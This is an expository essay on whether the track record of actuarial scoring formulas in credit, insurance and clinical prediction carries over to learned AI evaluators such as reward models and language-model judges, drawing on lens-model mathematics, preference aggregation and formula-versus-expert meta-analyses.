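# Where the actuarial precedent breaks down for learned AI evaluators

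## Explicit scoring formulas and learned evaluators

A scoring formula is a fixed rule that turns facts about a case into a number. Lenders use them to decide who gets a loan, insurers to set premiums, and testing companies to mark essays. In the United States, credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large stores and finance companies, and most of the largest banks and card issuers had adopted it by the end of the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). A formula costs a lot to build, but scoring a few million applications with it costs hardly more than scoring a few hundred. Formulas also have a good record of accuracy compared with experts, which is why people cite them as a precedent for learned AI evaluators.

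AI developers have a similar problem of volume. A language model can write far more answers than people can grade, so developers hand much of the grading to other AI systems. One common kind is the reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons of responses to score how good any response is. Another is the language-model judge, a general language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade or compare responses. The term "learned evaluator" covers both. Developers use the scores to compare systems and as the target when training a system to do better.

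People who trust learned evaluators sometimes cite banking and insurance, where mechanical scoring replaced human judgment and mostly worked. The strength of that precedent depends on how similar learned evaluators are to the scoring methods used there.

### A credit scorecard

A scorecard is an explicit formula that adds up points for listed facts about a case. In this invented example, a lender scores applicants on four facts and approves anyone with 100 points or more.

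| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none: 60; one: 35; two or more: 0 |
| Share of available credit in use | below 50%: 45; 50% to 90%: 25; above 90%: 5 |
| Time at current address | five years or more: 20; less: 10 |
| Applications for new credit in the past six months | none or one: 25; two or more: 10 |

Ana has missed no payments (60 points), uses 70% of her credit (25), moved house two years ago (10) and has applied for three new cards (10). Her total is 105, and she gets the loan. Ben missed one payment (35) but uses only 30% of his credit (45), has lived at his address for eight years (20) and has made no applications (25). His total is 125. Carla has the same record as Ben except that she uses 95% of her credit, which earns 5 points instead of 45. Her total is 85, and the lender turns her down.

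In the older way of lending, according to the Federal Reserve, an applicant who failed one of a loan officer's criteria could often be rejected regardless of the rest of the file. An officer with a rule against missed payments would have rejected Ben and accepted Ana. On the scorecard, Ben's strengths make up for the lapse.

Real scorecards are longer, typically with eight to fifteen characteristics, and their points come from data. The modeler takes a sample of past accounts, records what the lender knew at the start, and looks at how the borrowers then behaved. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's examination manual with text from 2007, puts the usual sample at 1,000 or more good accounts, 1,000 or more bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. In mainstream lending, "bad" normally includes accounts with a payment 90 days late or a debt the bank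 has written off. The modeler then fits a logistic regression, an equation in which the logarithm of the odds of repayment is a weighted sum of the facts known at the start. The last step, described in MathWorks' software documentation *About Credit Scorecards*, is to scale, shift and round the fitted values into convenient points.

So a score is the log-odds of repayment on a friendlier scale. Suppose the modeler sets that scale so that 100 points mean odds of 15 to 1 on repayment, and every further 20 points double the odds:

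odds = 15 × 2^((score − 100) / 20)

Ben's 125 points then mean odds of about 36 to 1, or a 2.7% chance of default. Carla's 85 mean about 9 to 1, or a 10% chance. If these predictions turn out wrong, the bank will notice. The FDIC suggests that examiners compare the delinquency rate in each band of scores to see whether it rises with the predicted risk. It does for FICO scores, the most widely used credit scores in the United States. According to Fair Isaac, the company that devised them, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people with scores below 520, compared with fewer than 1% among people at 760 or above.

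The bank sets the cut-off separately from the regression, by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Some banks send applications with mid-range scores to a human reviewer.

### Insurance tables and essay scorers

An insurance rating table works by multiplication, and actuaries fit it to how often policyholders make claims, how much each claim costs, or the two combined. In *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020) give a small example in which the logarithm of the expected cost of a car insurance claim is 5.8, plus 0.1 for each year of the driver's age, minus 0.15 if the driver is married. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product. For a 25-year-old married driver, the insurer multiplies a base of $330.30 by 12.182 for age and 0.861 for marriage, which gives an expected cost of about $3,464 per claim. Goldburd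 and colleagues prefer multiplication partly because a sum can produce a negative premium, and partly because a 10% surcharge for a traffic violation makes sense on any policy while a flat $500 does not. Because every factor is visible, an actuary can also spot an unreasonable one. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025), in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, point out that if a make of aircraft has no accidents in the data, an ordinary model of this type will predict an accident rate of zero for it. Insurers should not set prices from such estimates, and the book devotes a chapter to correcting them.

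A machine essay scorer also turns features into a number, but its builders fit it to examiners' marks rather than to a later outcome. Ellis Page, an American education researcher, built the first one in the 1960s. Classical scorers count features that a program can detect in a text, such as length, spelling errors, rare words and connecting phrases. Page called these countable features "proxes", for approximations, and distinguished them from the intrinsic qualities that examiners care about. The builders take essays that examiners have already marked and choose weights that bring the weighted sum of the counts as close as possible to the marks. Newer scorers use a neural network to find the features, but they are also fitted to examiners' marks. The data don't include whether the student goes on to write well, so they can't show that an examiner was wrong.

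### Reward models, judges and rubrics

To train a reward model, developers first collect comparisons. A rater, meaning a person whose judgments supply the training targets, sees a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developers take a neural network that outputs a single number for any response, and adjust its weights until the numbers fit the choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

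P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose the network gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% chance that a rater prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater preferred A, the penalty is 0.20, and the training procedure widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater preferred B, the penalty is 1.70, and the procedure pushes the scores together much harder.

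Credit scorecards also use the logistic function, but they use it to relate a score to a default rate. The reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A score of 2.0 therefore doesn't show by itself whether a response is good. It means only that raters would probably prefer that response to one that scored 0.5.

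Once the network fits the comparisons well enough, it can score new responses, so the developers don't need a rater for each one. They have the AI system they are training write many responses, then adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

A language-model judge needs no such fitting. A developer can write an instruction to rate the fluency of a summary from 1 to 5, paste in the summary, and get a rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. The judge receives one response, a pair or a list, along with the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Developers use judges to evaluate finished systems, to label data and to supply the reward in training, so the difference between a judge and a reward model lies partly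 in how each is built rather than in what it is used for.

Evidence that a judge works comes from testing it after it is built. Early studies mostly showed that the judge's scores correlated with human ratings on a test set. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow two terms from the social sciences, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently an evaluator gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is how well a score measures what its users take it to measure. They call agreement with another accepted measure convergent validity. Predictive validity means that the score forecasts something observable, as a credit score can. The case for language-model judges rests largely on convergent validity, and that evidence is no better than the human ratings the scores are compared with.

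The human ratings used to test AI judges can be unreliable. SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, is a standard test for these judges. Its annotators looked at five summaries together and rated each from 1 to 5, using a written definition of fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three later papers that tested judges on SummEval and found different conditions. The scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, the judges graded summaries singly or in pairs, and one paper gave the judge no definition of fluency. A high correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is still a finding under those conditions, but it is hard to say what both are measuring.

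Developers often give a judge a rubric, a written list of criteria with weights. The rubric score is the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets:

rubric score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

An answer to a question about chest pain might be scored on three criteria: whether it advises calling an ambulance (weight 5), lists other warning signs (weight 3), and avoids jargon (weight 2). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

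This looks much like the scorecard, with points for listed items and a total, but it differs in two ways. First, a person chose the weights 5, 3 and 2 without a regression on patients' outcomes. That may matter less than it seems, since Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, note that the output of a weighted sum often changes little with the exact weights, provided each item counts in the right direction. The second difference is harder to dismiss. The scorecard uses recorded facts, such as whether Ben missed a payment, while here a language model judges afresh whether each response "avoids jargon". How it reaches that judgment is as opaque as before, even though the points are added up explicitly.

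### What makes a method actuarial

*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, defines a method as actuarial only if it automatically follows a procedure fixed beforehand and its conclusions rest on empirically established relations between the data and the condition or event of interest. In clinical judgment, the alternative, a person combines the data in their head. The term is not limited to medicine. A life insurance agent uses clinical judgment when weighing a customer's risk factors from experience, and the actuarial method when using a table of life expectancies.

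They add that a computer can also automate clinical judgment. If a clinician sees dependency in a certain test answer, a programmer can write code that prints "dependency traits" whenever that answer appears. The program applies the rule consistently, but it is not actuarial because nobody has checked whether people who give that answer are dependent.

The second part of the definition depends on whether the formula's builders had outcomes or only labels to fit it to. An outcome is the event the score should predict, observed independently of any judge, such as a loan default or a death. A label is a human or AI judgment used as the training target when no outcome is available.

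Outcome data have flaws. Each bank chooses its own definition of a bad account. Rejected applicants never get a loan to default on, so modelers have to guess how they would have behaved, a practice lenders call reject inferencing. Accident data can also be patchy. When Chalk and colleagues tried to match US accident reports to the aircraft register, they could match only about half. Still, a borrower repays or doesn't, whatever the loan officer thought, so modelers can check their predictions against what happened.

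A reward model meets the first part of the definition because its weights are fixed after training and the same text always gets the same score. A defender can fairly argue that it also meets the second part. The network relies on an empirical relation between texts and raters' choices, and with enough data that relation can be as well established as any in banking. If the event of interest is which response raters will pick, the comparisons are outcome data and the reward model is actuarial.

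The reply holds only for that question. Developers mostly want the score to indicate something else, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or useful to the person who asked. Where they have only raters' labels, nobody has measured how the text relates to those qualities. The evaluator reproduces the raters' opinions of them at scale, which is close to the automated clinician of 1989. The exceptions are tasks with a check that does not depend on opinion, such as running code to see if it works. An evaluator fitted to such results could meet both parts.

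A language-model judge does somewhat worse on both counts. Many set-ups draw the judge's output partly at random, so the same input can get different grades. A judge that has only been prompted also starts work before anyone has established that its grades track anything that matters for the task. Developers compare its grades with human ratings later, if at all.

An actuarial method can use human judgment as input. Dawes and colleagues distinguish actuarial from clinical methods by how they combine data, and the data can come from any source. In one of their examples, a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine dimensions. The ratings were subjective, but the method was actuarial because Einhorn fitted a formula relating them to how long the patients survived. A reward model reverses this arrangement, with raw text as the input and human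 judgment as the target.

Dawes and colleagues also concede that it is not always clear where coding the data stops and combining them starts. For a scorecard the boundary is clear enough, because someone looks up the missed payments before the formula adds the points. A reward model does both inside one network. Earlier studies comparing formulas with experts mainly tested the combining, usually with data that had already been coded, so even if the formulas had won every comparison, the results would cover only part of what a learned evaluator does.

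Of the three precedents, grading is the closest. Essay scorers take in open-ended text and learn from human marks, as reward models learn from human preferences. Credit and insurance formulas have a more impressive history, but they are fitted to defaults and claims, and a good part of their trustworthiness came from those outcomes. The distinction between outcomes and human judgments is slightly less clear in education, where formulas often predict academic success. Dawes and colleagues remark that a grade-point average is objective only in that it averages many subjective judgments.

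That leaves four differences between the actuarial precedent and learned evaluators.

1. Nobody wrote down the criteria that a learned evaluator applies, whereas the builder of a scorecard can list every fact that earns points, even if, like Fair Isaac, the company keeps the list confidential.
2. Learned evaluators score open-ended text, while a scorecard starts from a handful of coded facts.
3. They learn mainly from labels, and credit and insurance formulas learn from outcomes.
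4. Developers use the scores to train the very systems that produce the text, so the responses shift towards whatever earns a high score.

The sections that follow test how much each of these matters.

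## The mathematics of imitating human raters

In the 1960s, psychologists took people who made the same kind of prediction repeatedly, fitted a formula to each person's past judgments, and used the formula in the person's place. The formula often predicted more accurately than the person, even though the psychologists used no outcomes to build it. Training a reward model on people's judgments is a more complex version of the same problem, so the model may also be able to outperform the people it learns from. This is the best mathematical argument for learning from labels, but it holds only under certain conditions.

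In these studies the person is the "judge" and the formula is a "model of the judge".

### The lens model equation

Suppose a judge rates many cases, and the file on each case contains the same list of numbers, or cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe the standard method, which fits two regressions to the same cues:

judge's rating = weighted sum of the cues + residual

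outcome = weighted sum of the cues, with different weights + residual

Four correlations then describe how judge and outcome are related.

- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's weighted sum. It is high if the judge applies a steady rule.
- Re is the same thing for the outcome, and measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weighs the cues roughly as the outcome warrants.
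- C is the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive if the judge gets something right that the weighted sum misses.

To derive the judge's accuracy, rescale ratings and outcomes so that each has a variance of 1. Their correlation is then equal to their covariance. Each side is a weighted sum plus a residual, so the covariance has four parts. Two of these are zero, because least-squares regression leaves residuals that have no correlation with any cue. The weighted sums have standard deviations Rs and Re, so their covariance is G × Re × Rs. The residuals have standard deviations √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²), and their covariance is C times both. Adding the two gives the lens model equation:

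accuracy of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Now replace the judge with the judge's own weighted sum. The second term disappears along with the residual, and Rs becomes 1 because a formula is perfectly consistent:

accuracy of the model = G × Re

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, subtracted one from the other to find when the model wins:

G × Re × (1 − Rs) > C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

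The left side is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy the model loses by leaving out whatever the judge knows beyond the weighted sum. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, C can differ from zero if the researchers omitted a cue the judge uses or if the judge uses cues nonlinearly. Researchers can build the model without outcomes, but they need outcomes to check whether it satisfies the condition.

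### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested this on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. It was a hard case because clinicians at the time believed the scores had to be read as a pattern, which a weighted sum ought to miss. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the MMPI profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed by a hospital as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

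The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses. The typical model of a clinician reached 0.31. Goldberg's averages for the whole sample were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, 1 − Rs = 0.23 and C = 0.08, and the two square roots were 0.89 and 0.64. So:

- loss through inconsistency: 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072
- loss from leaving out the rest: 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046

The difference is 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reports from unrounded figures. The models beat 25 of the 29 clinicians. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patient profiles and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models still beat their clinicians. Later meta-analyses also found that models of judges outperform the judges on average.

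However, making a typical clinician consistent raised the correlation by only 0.03. Goldberg's earlier actuarial formula for telling the two diagnoses apart, which simply adds three of the scores and subtracts two, reached 0.44 on the same patients, 0.16 higher than the typical clinician.

### Random error and shared error

In a less often cited result, Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings for each patient, and this average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A model he fitted to the averaged ratings correlated only 0.33.

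The equation explains why. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so 1 − Rs fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and the model had less to gain. C also rose from 0.08 to 0.13, presumably because the clinicians shared some nonlinear insight that showed up more clearly once their individual errors cancelled out, and the model did not retain that insight.

Neither averaging nor fitting removes mistakes that the clinicians share. If all of them give too much weight to the same score, the average does too, and so does any formula fitted to it. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that the method will fall short if judges have "common misconceptions" about the information. Such mistakes lower G, which rose only from 0.68 to 0.72 when Goldberg averaged the 29 clinicians' judgments.

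In an invented example, raters mark written answers out of 10. Each rater's marks contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, and every rater gives half a point too much to answers that sound confident. Averaging the marks of 100 raters reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.1 points but leaves the half-point bias unchanged. A network fitted to the marks will also remove most of the random error, because nothing in the text predicts it. The network will still learn the bias, because a confident tone is easy to detect, and more labels will make it reproduce the bias more accurately.

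A reward model usually learns from the pooled labels of many raters, so Goldberg's averaged clinician is a better comparison than any individual clinician. There is still a reasonable case for using a reward model. The model of the average did better than the typical clinician (0.33 to 0.28) and nearly as well as the whole panel, which had to read every profile. Goldberg recommended modelling the average where experts' time is short, as it is in AI development.

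### Which facts, and how much weight

One explanation for why models of judges work is that the formula captures the expert's policy without the noise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tested this by comparing models of judges with formulas that contained no expert weights. For each task, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each fact should count. They also tried weighting every fact equally, after putting all of them on a common scale. The table shows the correlation with the outcome in five data sets.

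| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
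| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights beat both in every task. The last column overstates regression's accuracy, because the researchers chose and tested the regression weights on the same cases. On new cases, equal weights beat regression in three of the four tasks for which Dawes gives a figure. These results suggest that the experts' choice of weights added little accuracy. As with rubrics, the exact weights matter little. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

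Experts contributed earlier, by choosing the facts, coding them as numbers, and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes argues that people are good at this and bad at combining the results. A study of bankers shows how much the coding can matter. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers beat the models fitted to their own judgments. Many of the ratios were badly skewed, so Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models to the same judgments of the same firms. This time 72% of the models beat the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly, against 74% for the average loan officer.

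### What is left when the input is raw text

With raw text, nobody has chosen the features beforehand, so the network has to learn from the labels which features of a response matter and in which direction. A mistake the raters share can therefore affect the choice of features as well as their weights. Some of those features come from the network's earlier training on general text and can bring biases that no rater expressed. Dawes's formulas also need each fact to count in the same direction regardless of the others. A higher test score is never a bad sign for a graduate applicant, but more detail improves some answers and spoils others, so "equal weights" has no obvious meaning for raw text.

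In the lens model, the covariance still splits in the same way when both weighted sums are replaced by the best possible predictions from the full text, however complicated. If the raters have no information beyond the text, their residuals are pure inconsistency and C is zero. A flexible enough network trained on enough labels should then outperform the typical rater whenever G is positive. This is an argument for reward models. They also improve on Goldberg's formulas in one respect, because they can capture nonlinear insight that a weighted sum discards.

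Learned evaluators can also pick up raters' nonlinear mistakes. C also rises above zero when a rater looks up a fact or runs a piece of code. In their meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth found that models had a smaller advantage over judges who had to work out the cues themselves than over judges who were given them, and raters who read a chatbot's answer have to work out all the cues themselves.

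A single network must also score every response with the same parameters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can lead a fitted score to contradict a unanimous vote. It describes a proof for a simple kind of reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features taken from a language model. Training picks the weights that best fit all the comparisons together. If many comparisons pull the weights one way, the best overall fit can put a response below another that every rater liked less. Later work extends the proof to richer models. It shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

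### Raters who want different things

So far we have assumed that raters all aim at the same thing, with varying success, but often they don't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when a developer fits one score to comparisons from people who disagree.

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, A and B. Sixty of them slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1.0 and B at 0.9. The other forty value A at 0 and B at 1.0. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this exactly when the score of A exceeds that of B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model therefore gives A the higher score, even though the mean value of A is only 0.60 and that of B is 0.94.

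No method could correct this from the same data. Suppose instead that the 60 valued A at 1.0 and B at 0, while the 40 valued A at 0.9 and B at 1.0. The votes would be identical, but A would have the higher mean, 0.96 to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm that receives only such comparisons can always rank options by their mean value.

The example relies on decisive raters, but real people waver over close calls, which gives some information about how much they care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person's chance of picking A is the logistic function of β times the difference in value, so a higher β means more decisive choices. With β = 10, the 60 raters pick A only 73% of the time, A's overall share falls to 44%, and the fitted score correctly favours B. A wins only when β is above about 16.

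With more than two responses, the fitted scores follow a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French mathematician. The Borda count of a response is its average share of the vote against a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores put responses in the same order. At the scores that minimize the training penalty, nudging any one of them makes no difference to first order. For each response y, this condition works out as

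Borda count of y = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(z))))

The right side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so the response with the higher Borda count always has the higher score. The identity goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, which no real reward model has.

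Borda count gives the same order as the mean if raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. It also limits the influence of a few people with extreme views. But it tends to favor middling responses. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equal groups of readers, where one group loves long summaries, one loves short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the higher mean value, but medium ones beat each of them with a little over 50% of the vote.

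The order also depends on which rivals are in the data. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They found the same problem in 5,101 people's answers to a Pew survey question about buying an electric car. The Borda count winner was no political group's favourite, and a modest change in how often each answer came up as a rival changed the winner. Language models make this worse by producing many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone still has to define how similar two responses must be to count as one.

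Sometimes no set of scores can match the raters' preferences. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even if each rater's preferences are consistent. To match each majority, the preferred response must score ln 2 higher than the other, but the three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero.

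Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect this to the features that a network extracts from text. Coarse features lose information by lumping different responses together. Finer features separate them but expose more of these circles. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A scorecard with ten facts is coarse by design, so lenders have seldom had to think about this tradeoff.

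### Pooled events and pooled opinions

Actuaries also pool people who differ, but it does them much less harm. Suppose an insurer covers 600 people with a 1% chance of dying this year and 400 with a 5% chance, and can't tell which are which. It should expect 6 + 20 = 26 deaths, a rate of 2.6%. That rate is wrong for every individual, but it is right for the pool, whose claims the insurer has to pay. If the mix of customers changes, the insurer will see it in the death count.

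The 60% vote for A is also correct for its pool, but only as a count of votes. A developer who wants to know which response does more good needs to know how much each person gains or loses, which votes don't show. Insurers do record amounts, since every claim has a cost. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on amounts recovers the mean even when the people behind the data differ in unrecorded ways. Developers could ask raters for numbers, but one person's 0.9 may not mean the same as another's.

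Raters can also vote tactically, because under Borda count a rater can shift the result in their favor by misreporting a preference. By contrast, a borrower gains nothing by defaulting to influence next year's scorecard.

Halpern and colleagues note that prominent training pipelines reduce each set of votes to a single majority label before fitting, so a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one. The voters are also seldom a fair sample of users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a system trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining those contractors' views, not society's preferences.

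### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to report the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible values for each response instead of one number. Some raters in their data set had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and the training data did not record which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. That is a good trade, but it depended on the developers wanting caution, because the range shows that people disagree without settling whose view should count.

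Collecting more from each rater also helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough, under some assumptions, to recover how preferences are distributed in the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. *MixDPO* (2026) builds differences in strength into the training method, whereas earlier work on diverse preferences mostly assumed that everyone feels equally strongly. Shirali and colleagues found a limit for methods that train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Even if every type of rater labels every pair, such a method can be guaranteed to reach the right answer only if it ignores the pairs on which the types disagree. Avoiding this limit requires training a reward model for each type, which takes more resources.

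Other researchers drop the score. In Nash learning, the developer trains a system so that, against any rival system, raters prefer its responses at least half the time. When preferences form a cycle, the system chooses among responses at random. Gölz and colleagues compared methods by the worst-case ratio of the average value users could have had to the average value they get. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2, and Nash learning achieves that bound. For large β, the usual approach does at best about half as well, and it can do far worse when developers also require the trained system to stay close to its starting point, as they normally do. With β = 10, even Nash learning may deliver only a fifth of the attainable value in the worst case.

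A developer can also train separate reward models for different groups, or adapt one to each user. This avoids forcing everyone into one ranking, although Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that personalized systems will narrow what people read and confirm what they already think. The problem of combining opinions also remains. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes such methods as changing the electorate without fixing the faults of the voting rule, since the members of any group still disagree among themselves. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a method can take account of diverse views and still train a model towards a single answer where several would have been acceptable.

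## Comparisons with human raters and with known outcomes

Goldberg could compare the accuracy of clinicians and their models because the hospital had recorded a diagnosis for every patient. The claim that formulas beat experts is based on studies like this, where researchers can check who was right. Researchers who test learned evaluators seldom have a recorded outcome to check against, so they mostly compare the evaluator's judgments with those of human raters.

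### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison and restated them with Dawes and Faust in 1989. The expert and the formula must judge each case from the same data, and researchers must test the formula on cases they did not use to build it.

The largest collection of such comparisons covers 136 studies. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe how Grove's team chose them. Each study compared human judgment with a mechanical procedure for predicting something about health or human behavior. The team excluded studies in which the two methods were applied to different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge the hard cases. They relaxed Meehl's first condition by letting the clinician have more information than the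 formula, as happened in most of the studies, but never the reverse.

The team put all the accuracy figures on one scale and counted any difference below 0.1 as a tie. A difference of 0.1 is about the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10% and finds it substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

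So the popular summary is about half right, and it is more accurate to say that formulas seldom lose. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because a formula usually costs less. A tie in these studies meant equal accuracy about outcomes such as parole violations, treatment results and bankruptcies. The same reasoning would favor a learned evaluator that equalled its raters in that sense, but one that ties with them on a test of agreement has only matched their opinions.

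The mechanical side of the comparison included any procedure whose output others could reproduce exactly, even if nobody had fitted it to data. A reward model with fixed weights would qualify, and so might a rubric. One of the oldest studies that Grove and Meehl describe used something very like a rubric. In 1941 Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by scoring them on 30 items. Some items were nearly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were highly interpretive judgments of character. Wittman set the weights by hand, based on how often earlier researchers had mentioned each item and how important they had considered it.

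The scale picked out 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Across all five grades of outcome, weighted by the number of patients in each, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The scale did this well despite its vague items and hand-set weights, which is encouraging for people who grade with rubrics. The outcome was a judgment too, made by the therapy staff at a meeting after treatment. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier prognosis influenced it, but that would have helped the psychiatrists.

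### The pathologists and the 193 patients

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, mentioned earlier for its use of human ratings as inputs, also shows what can happen when the only target is an expert's opinion. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients and rated each slide on nine features, then for overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn knew how many months each had survived.

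According to Dawes's 1979 paper, the overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. Yet when Einhorn put the nine feature ratings into a regression, they did predict survival. The pathologists had seen the relevant signs on the slides but had not combined them in a way that predicted how long the patient would live.

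Modeling the pathologists' judgments could not have fixed this. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) includes the study in a meta-analysis, where replacing the pathologists with formulas fitted to their own severity ratings changed accuracy by −0.01. The same nine inputs gave a useful formula when it was fitted to survival times and a useless one when it was fitted to the pathologists' ratings. Without the survival times, Einhorn could have built only the useless formula, and checking it against the pathologists' ratings would not have revealed the problem, which was in the ratings themselves.

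### Gains by type of criterion

Kaufmann and Wittmann mainly studied how much accuracy improves when a model of a person's judgments replaces the person. In the lens model equation, this gain is G × Re minus the judge's accuracy. They collected 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The average gain was 0.07, and the model did better than the person in 42 of the tasks. The gain was much larger over novices (0.12) than over experts (0.03), which is mildly encouraging for AI developers whose raters are not specialists.

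They also sorted the tasks by what counted as the right answer: an objective criterion (such as a bankruptcy or a day's temperature), a test score, or a subjective criterion (another person's judgment).

| Criterion | Tasks | Models | Average gain | 95% interval | Gain corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 33 | 857 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Test score | 15 | 177 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 | −0.01 |
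| Subjective | 4 | 76 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 | 0.02 |

Only the objective row has an interval that excludes zero. The test-score average also depends heavily on one study, in which eight students guessed other students' attitudes and exam marks. Two of that study's four tasks show gains of 0.73 and 0.67. Weighting each task by its number of judges reproduces the published average of 0.07, but leaving out that study lowers it to about −0.01.

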